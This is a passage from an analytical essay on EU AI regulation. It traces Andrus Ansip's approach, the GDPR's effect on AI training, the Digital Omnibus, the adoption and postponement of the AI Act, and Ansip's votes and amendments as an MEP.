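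The GDPR's data minimisation rule limits organisations to the personal data they need, but many AI systems improve with more data. Sartor's solution was to make the data less personal rather than reduce the amount. For example, a hospital can pseudonymise its records by replacing names with codes and keeping the key separate. This works well for cancer diagnosis, because the software needs the scan and the outcome but not the patient's name. It works less well for chatbots, because developers train them on enormous amounts of text with names and private details scattered throughout.

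Chivot and Castro argued that the right to human review makes it expensive to automate decisions such as those on loans, and that the law holds software to a higher standard than the bank clerk it replaces. They also pointed out that nobody can fully explain how some neural networks reach their results. They proposed that rights of appeal and explanation should depend on how serious the decision is, regardless of whether a person or a computer makes it. This was their best proposal, because an unfair refusal does the same damage either way. But that is as much a reason to extend the applicant's protection to human decisions as to remove it from automated ones. The right to human review also matters little for cancer diagnosis as long as a doctor makes the final decision.

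They offered little evidence that the GDPR had harmed AI. They cited a survey in which data scientists named access to data as the greatest obstacle to their projects, but the survey dates from 2017, before the GDPR applied. They also cited an estimate that the largest global companies would spend $7.8 billion on initial compliance, but high compliance costs don't show that the law held back AI.

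Sartor's reassurance is limited, because he argued only that authorities can interpret the GDPR without putting European companies at a disadvantage, not that they do. He also warned that vague rules combined with heavy fines might discourage small companies, the ones Ansip most wanted to help, from trying anything new. A large platform can pay lawyers to work out what "compatible" means, but a start-up with five employees may drop the project. On the evidence available by 2020, Ansip was probably right that AI and strong data protection could coexist, but too relaxed about the burden of legal uncertainty.

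### What the Digital Omnibus would change

The von der Leyen Commission decided that interpreting the GDPR was not enough, and on 19 November 2025 it proposed to amend the regulation as part of the Digital Omnibus, a package intended to simplify EU digital law. SiliconANGLE's *EU set to relax data protection rules to boost AI growth* (2025), based on a leaked draft, linked the plan to complaints from American technology companies and investors that EU rules made Europe less competitive. It also cited a report of pressure from the Trump administration.

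The proposal would add provisions on AI to the GDPR for the first time. A developer could use personal data to build and run an AI system on the basis of "legitimate interest", without asking for consent. The Commission also wanted to let developers, under certain conditions, process sensitive data such as information about health or political opinions. It proposed a narrower definition of personal data, so that pseudonymised data would no longer always fall under the law.

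The Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026) announced that the member states had agreed their position on 21 October 2026. They accepted the provision on legitimate interest but rejected the new definition of personal data. The EU's data protection authorities had warned that the new definition would weaken protection considerably, according to White's *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*. The governments also added safeguards to the exemption for sensitive data, according to The Brussels Times' *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns* (2026).

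None of this is law yet. Parliament expects to settle its position in February 2027 and will then negotiate with the member states. Agreement may be difficult. MEPs have tabled more than 1,000 amendments on privacy, according to noyb's *Ranking* (2026). *EU-Staaten entscheiden über Cookie-Banner, KI-Training und Co* (Ströbele Romero, 2026) described the camps in Parliament as still far apart. The changes to the AI Act passed separately and have been in force since July 2026.

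Commentators disagree about how much the provision on AI training would change. KIberblick's *Daten-Omnibus* (2026) pointed out that AI companies already often rely on legitimate interest, although lawyers dispute whether they may. On this view, the amendment would mainly confirm existing practice. The privacy group noyb sees a much larger change. In its *AI* (2026), the campaigner Max Schrems called the text "a digital expropriation of Europeans", and the group argued that it would automatically make almost any use of personal data for AI lawful, including the use of decades-old chats and posts by people who have never been customers of an AI company.

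The disagreement is about the GDPR's balancing test, under which people's rights can outweigh a company's legitimate interest. Rudl (2026), in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*, reported that the member states would keep the GDPR's existing article as the legal basis, together with the right to object. noyb's "automatically" is too strong if courts continue to apply the test case by case, but accurate if they decide that the new article has already settled the balance in the developers' favour. The right to object is of limited use either way, because few people know whether a training set contains their old posts.

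Schrems also argued that the change would mostly help large American companies, because most European ones don't have comparable data or capital. Ansip said something very similar in 2018. If the platforms' main advantage is the data they already hold, a law that lets every company use its own data more freely will help the platforms most. Smaller developers would gain some legal certainty, which Sartor thought they needed, but the law wouldn't give them more data.

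Some critics of the Omnibus still defend something like Ansip's original view. In September 2026, Berjon argued in *A Real Digital Omnibus for European Competitiveness and Security* that competitiveness depends on good regulation, because businesses invest where rules are clear and protections dependable. That is plausible, but it supports making the rules on AI training clearer as well as strong, and Ansip's promise to leave the GDPR untouched did not make them clearer.

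### Investment and Europe's position in 2026

"There is quite some ground to catch up," Ansip said of investment in a speech on 10 April 2018, quoted in Central Banking's *Investment key to Europe’s digital future, says Commission’s Ansip*. He never claimed that data alone would be enough. The Commission's strategy, published two weeks later, sought at least €20 billion of public and private investment by the end of 2020, then €20 billion a year over the following decade.

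The €1.5 billion from the EU research budget was 7.5% of the first target. The rest had to come from national governments and companies, which the Commission could not compel to invest. It is uncertain whether Europe met either target. Both would be weak tests of Ansip's policy, because they counted money that companies would have invested anyway.

The United States and China were already well ahead of Europe. The Austrian MEP Barbara Kappel said in a written statement, recorded in the European Parliament's *Μια ολοκληρωμένη ευρωπαϊκή βιομηχανική πολιτική για την τεχνητή νοημοσύνη και τη ρομποτική* (2019), that the United States had accounted for more than half of the world's AI investment in 2018 and that China planned to build an AI industry worth $150 billion by 2030. Karmenu Vella, who spoke for the Commission in that debate, conceded that Europe would not "regain leadership in AI" without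 sufficient funding.

Europe still trails both countries in 2026. The companies that noyb expects to profit most from Europeans' data are all American (OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX). Ansip was right that the platforms' data put Europe at a disadvantage, but he probably gave data too much weight compared with money. Much of the text that developers use to train chatbots is on the public web, where a European company can collect it too. The company also needs capital to pay for computers and engineers, and neither the free-flow regulation nor a looser GDPR would provide that capital.

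## The von der Leyen Commission's AI law and Ansip's votes on it

The policy of issuing ethics guidelines before legislating did not long outlast Ansip's term. On 16 July 2019, two weeks after he left office, Ursula von der Leyen asked Parliament to elect her as the next Commission president. In the programme she presented to MEPs, she promised to propose legislation on the "human and ethical implications" of AI within her first 100 days. She won with 383 votes, nine more than she needed. Parliament had asked for legislation in its 2017 robotics resolution, so the pledge may have gained her some support, although it was one of many. The pledge can't have been a response to any failure of the guidelines, because the trial of the experts' assessment list had only begun in June.

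### The argument for binding rules

Like Ansip, von der Leyen thought Europeans had to be able to trust AI, but she wanted the law to give them a reason to trust it. In *Press remarks by President von der Leyen on the Commission's new strategy* (2020), she compared high-risk AI with cars, chemicals, cosmetics and toys, which "have to be tested and certified" before they enter the European market. By high-risk AI she meant systems that could interfere with people's rights, and she was particularly concerned about recruitment, healthcare, transport and policing. She gave the example of a diagnostic tool that works badly for women because its developers trained it mainly on data from men.

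The comparison with toys is the best argument against relying on voluntary guidelines. A patient can't inspect the data behind a diagnosis, just as a parent can't test a toy's paint for lead. If testing is optional, a manufacturer that skips it has lower costs than one that does it properly. A legal duty removes much of that advantage. It also protects people who never chose the product, for whom Ansip's commercial case for ethics is weak.

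The comparison is weaker on testing, because a laboratory can measure lead against a fixed limit, but there is no agreed test for the data "free of any bias" that von der Leyen wanted. Developers can measure fairness in several ways, and a system that does well on one measure may do badly on another. An AI law therefore has to rely more on procedures, such as checking data and keeping records, than on a pass mark.

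Margrethe Vestager, the executive vice-president who took charge of digital policy, based her argument on how serious the harm could be. In a 2020 speech that Delcker reported for Politico, she said that AI could work miracles but could also lead to discrimination and amplify existing prejudices. The possibility of such harm is a reason to want enforceable rules for the riskiest uses, though it is not direct evidence that voluntary principles had failed. Vestager also admitted that it was hard to define which uses were high-risk, a question on which the Commission had received about 1,200 responses.

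When the Commission proposed the law in April 2021, its press release quoted Vestager as saying that on AI, "trust is a must, not a nice to have". Ansip's press statements had used both phrases to introduce an earlier, different policy, "trust is a must" in March 2018 and "not a nice-to-have" that December.

### From the White Paper to the AI Act

The Commission published its White Paper on AI on 19 February 2020, the 81st day of von der Leyen's term. This was within her deadline, but she had promised legislation, and a White Paper only sets out options for consultation. The Commission needed more time to study the question and proposed the legislation 14 months later.

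Under the White Paper, AI would normally count as high-risk only if both the sector and the particular use were risky. Software that schedules hospital appointments would usually not qualify, because the use carries little risk even though healthcare is a sensitive sector. The Commission suggested treating a few uses as high-risk in any sector, including recruitment and remote biometric identification (recognising people at a distance, for example by their faces). Suppliers of AI that was not high-risk would be able to apply for a voluntary quality label.

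The White Paper drew on two pieces of work from Ansip's period. The Commission published it alongside the report on gaps in the safety and liability rules, which it had promised for mid-2019 in his strategy. The White Paper also used feedback on the Ethics Guidelines. Existing law already covered several of the guidelines' seven requirements, but in many sectors it did not specifically cover transparency, traceability and human oversight. This gap gave the Commission a more precise reason to legislate than it had in 2018.

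The Commission proposed the AI Act on 21 April 2021. Parliament and the member states adopted it in 2024, and it entered into force on 1 August that year. The table shows the main duties and when they were originally due to apply.

| Category | Examples | Main rule | Original start |
|---|---|---|---|
| Banned uses | Social scoring; manipulating people in ways that cause serious harm | Nobody may supply or use such systems in the EU | February 2025 |
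| High-risk systems | Recruitment, credit scoring, AI in medical devices | Suppliers manage risks, check data, keep records and make human oversight possible | August 2026 for listed uses, August 2027 for AI in regulated products |
| Transparency duties | Chatbots, deepfakes | People learn that they are dealing with AI or that AI made the content | August 2026 |
| General-purpose models | The models behind ChatGPT and similar services | Developers document the model and summarise its training data; the most powerful models need risk assessments | August 2025 |

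The law imposes few or no new duties for most other AI systems. Fines for the banned uses can reach €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

In credit scoring, for example, the high-risk duties require the supplier to examine its training data for bias and document how the system works. The bank has to assess the system's effects on fundamental rights before using it, and a suitably trained person has to oversee it. A rejected applicant can ask the bank what part the system played in the decision and can complain to a public authority. The supplier still doesn't have to publish its code, so the law keeps Ansip's distinction between explaining a decision and revealing an algorithm. But authorities can demand the documentation, which a company could have withheld under the guidelines.

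Von der Leyen's phrase "tested and certified" somewhat overstated what the law requires. Most suppliers of the listed high-risk systems carry out the assessment themselves, much as companies did with the experts' list. Unlike with the list, an authority can check the result and fine a supplier that has not complied.

The rules on general-purpose models show a drawback of legislating early. The Commission's 2021 proposal contained no specific duties for them, and OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, while MEPs were still working on the text. Agence Europe's *MEPs ready to negotiate on artificial intelligence framework with EU Council* reported that by May 2023 the committees responsible had added duties for developers of foundation models, which can be adapted to many tasks, with fines of up to €10 million or 2% of turnover. This confirmed Ansip's 2016 warning that laws had to keep up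 with technology. But it is also an argument against waiting for the technology to settle, since MEPs could add the missing rules quickly only because they already had a bill before them.

### How much of the difference was timing

Ansip's Commission planned no AI law for the rest of its term, but it already foresaw a legal framework in its 2018 strategy, and its own experts later recommended exploring binding rules. The preamble to the AI Act, as adopted by the European Parliament (2024), refers to the experts' seven requirements. The act's articles on high-risk systems turn much of what the experts wanted on data, transparency, human oversight and accuracy into legal duties. Environmental well-being is mostly left to voluntary codes.

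Von der Leyen also kept the economic side of Ansip's policy. In the same remarks of February 2020, she called for more than €20 billion of AI investment a year and for spaces where companies and researchers could share data. If Ansip had stayed in charge of digital policy, the next Commission might well have proposed some kind of AI law too.

Timing doesn't explain everything, however. Juncker's Commission proposed no AI law in the more than two years after Parliament requested legislation. Von der Leyen committed herself to one before the results of the pilot were in. In effect, the two Commissions disagreed about who should bear the risks of uncertainty. If the EU waits for evidence of harm, people may be harmed in the meantime. If it legislates first, companies may pay for precautions that turn out to be useless, and small companies will find this hardest. Ansip worried more about the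 second danger, at least in what he said as commissioner.

### Ansip's amendments as an MEP

Ansip could influence the rules from Parliament's committee on the internal market and consumer protection. In January 2021 the committee was working on a non-binding report by the Irish centre-right MEP Deirdre Clune about the digital single market and AI for consumers. Parltrack's *10 Amendments of Andrus ANSIP related to 2020/2216(INI)* lists his proposed changes. Parltrack's *9 Amendments of Ivars IJABS related to 2020/2216(INI)* lists several of the same changes under the name of Ijabs, a Latvian liberal. Ansip's signature therefore shows that he agreed with the wording, but he may not have written it.

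In the amendments, Ansip called for an "innovation-friendly regulatory environment" and for closer work with industry and the United States on technical standards. He also wanted national authorities to recognise each other's decisions, so that enforcement would not split the single market. He was applying to AI his earlier argument against having 28 sets of national rules.

Clune's draft already supported regulatory sandboxes, which are supervised trials under relaxed rules, apparently for start-ups and small companies regardless of how risky their products were. Ansip and his colleagues took a more cautious approach in their amendment, which would have authorities consider both the risk and the possible benefit to society. Authorities might then admit a start-up with a promising cancer test but reject one with a dangerous product and little to offer.

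Two other amendments revealed more about his view of legislation. According to one, the regulatory framework should support trustworthy AI and protect consumers well, to strengthen their confidence. According to the other, only a "clear and legally certain legislative framework" would be decisive for public trust in high-risk uses. In 2018 Ansip had linked trust mainly to ethics guidelines and companies' own behaviour, but he now put his name to the view that it depended on law. The change should not be exaggerated, because the Commission had already announced legislation and supporting a clear law in principle committed him to little.

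Another amendment was in tension with the demand for legal certainty. It stated that a concrete definition of AI was unnecessary because there was no common definition of cybersecurity or even of the internet. Leaving AI undefined might keep a law flexible, but a company would find it hard to know whether the law applied to its software. The EU eventually defined AI, and Chambers' *The latest version of the Artificial Intelligence Act* (2023) lists the rewritten definition among Parliament's most significant changes to the proposal.

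Ansip voted for Clune's report on 14 April 2021, a week before the Commission proposed the AI Act. The committee adopted it by 39 votes to none, with five Greens abstaining, according to the Finnish version of the European Parliament's minutes, *Pöytäkirja* (2021). In the final resolution, which Parltrack summarises, Parliament called on the Commission to regulate AI comprehensively. The resolution passed by 571 votes to 17, with 105 abstentions.

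Later that year a special committee on AI debated who should supervise the future law. In his draft report, the German centre-right MEP Axel Voss preferred a European AI board to "a costly new EU Agency". The European Parliament's *Amendments 826* (2021) records that Ansip and five other liberals wanted to strengthen this to "strongly prefers" and to give representatives of private companies seats on the board. A group of socialist MEPs argued that a single agency would be more cost-effective, because supervising AI required expertise in many fields.

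Ansip also signed a milder amendment with Dragoş Tudorache and Stéphane Séjourné. It dropped the comparison with an agency, so it is unclear how strongly he felt. The act eventually set up a board of member-state representatives, with industry in a separate advisory forum, and made an AI Office inside the Commission responsible for supervising general-purpose models.

Ansip had a formal role in the AI Act as a vice-chair of the internal market committee. According to the European Parliament's *Protokol* (2022), he co-chaired a joint meeting with the civil liberties committee on 30 June 2022, though this is little evidence of what he thought of the bill. Agence Europe's *Artificial intelligence, MEPs insist on importance of impact assessments* reports that MEPs discussed some 3,000 amendments at the meeting.

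### His abstention in May 2023

The two committees voted on their version of the AI Act on 11 May 2023, and Ansip abstained. The European Parliament's *Results of roll-call votes* (2023) lists 83 members in favour, 7 against and 12 abstaining. Agence Europe gave the number in favour as 84. Fourteen members of Ansip's liberal group, Renew Europe, supported the text, including Tudorache, who had helped draft it. The only other Renew members to abstain were Dita Charanzová and Morten Løkkegaard.

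Ansip does not appear to have explained his abstention publicly. The text he abstained on went well beyond the Commission's proposal. Besides the duties for foundation models, it banned real-time biometric identification in public places and classified the recommendation systems of very large online platforms as high-risk. Someone who wanted light regulation could have objected to any of these additions. But the text also encouraged sandboxes, which Ansip had supported.

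The list of other abstainers also does little to explain Ansip's abstention. The 12 abstainers included five members of the far-right Identity and Democracy group and two from The Left, who are unlikely to have shared his reasons. Charanzová, who also abstained, had signed the "strongly prefers" amendment with him in 2021, but so had Svenja Hahn, who voted in favour. The abstention shows that Ansip was unwilling either to endorse this version of the law or to vote against it.

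The full Parliament approved its negotiating position on 14 June 2023 by 499 votes to 28, with 93 abstentions, Agence Europe reported. After a deal with the member states in December, Parliament adopted the final act on 13 March 2024 by 523 votes to 46, with 49 abstentions. HowTheyVote.eu's *Artificial Intelligence Act* lists 80 Renew members as voting in favour, 2 against, 7 abstaining and 13 not voting.

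These totals don't show how Ansip voted on either day. His abstention in committee is a poor guide to his final vote, because negotiators had since changed the text, for example by allowing the police to use real-time biometric identification in some cases. His group was enthusiastic about the law. Renew Europe's *AI Act Parliament approves landmark deal for world's first horizontal AI laws* (2024) said that the group had "worked relentlessly" for protection against high-risk AI.

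### The partial retreat since 2025

The EU soon began to withdraw or postpone some of its plans, starting with liability. In September 2022 the Commission had proposed an AI liability directive to make it easier for victims to win compensation. It would have let courts order companies to disclose evidence about high-risk systems. If a company had breached a relevant duty, courts could in some circumstances have presumed that the breach caused the system's harmful output, instead of requiring the victim to prove it. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement, and formally did so that autumn.

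Victims are still better off than they were in 2018. The EU adopted a new product liability directive in 2024, which member states must apply to products sold from 9 December 2026. It treats software as a product and takes account of a system's ability to keep learning after sale. A court may presume a defect if the technology makes it excessively difficult for the victim to prove one. This solves much of the problem of the self-learning robot that MEPs had raised in 2017. One of Ansip's 2021 amendments had called for an update of the product liability rules.

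But the directive lets people claim compensation for injury, damaged property or lost data, and a credit-scoring system that discriminates usually causes none of these. The withdrawn proposal would have helped rejected loan applicants more.

The second step was the Digital Omnibus of November 2025, which covered the AI Act as well as the GDPR. Standards bodies were late in producing the technical standards that would tell companies how to meet the high-risk duties, so the Commission proposed to start those duties once standards or other support were ready, with final deadlines in case they never were. MEPs preferred fixed dates and adopted their position by 569 votes to 45, according to the European Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence Act*. They also supported more flexibility for medium-sized companies and lighter AI Act duties for products that other EU laws already regulate.

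Parliament gave the amendments its final approval on 16 June 2026, by 423 votes to 57 with 174 abstentions, as Matheson's *EU Parliament approves amendments to the AI Act* (2026) recorded. They have been in force since July, just before the first high-risk duties were to begin. The duties for listed uses such as recruitment and credit scoring now start on 2 December 2027, 16 months later than originally planned, and those for AI in regulated products on 2 August 2028, a year later than planned.

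The politics had shifted towards the AI Act's sceptics. According to the parliamentary committee's report, the Swedish conservative Arba Kokalari was one of the two MEPs who steered the changes through Parliament. She had voted against the act in committee in 2023, when Ansip abstained.

The retreat is mostly a delay and not a return to Ansip's approach. The bans and the duties for general-purpose models remain binding, and companies can't replace the high-risk duties with a voluntary code. The same package also added a ban on AI that makes sexualised images of people without their consent, after a scandal involving Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, according to Agence Europe's *European Parliament gives final green light to simplification of EU rules*. Companies now have a legal text and a date, whereas in 2018 the Commission had neither drafted a law nor set a date for one.

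Because of the delay, loan applicants rejected by a bank's software have to rely mainly on the GDPR until December 2027, as they did when Ansip was in office. If the EU postpones the high-risk duties again, the practical difference between the two Commissions will shrink further.
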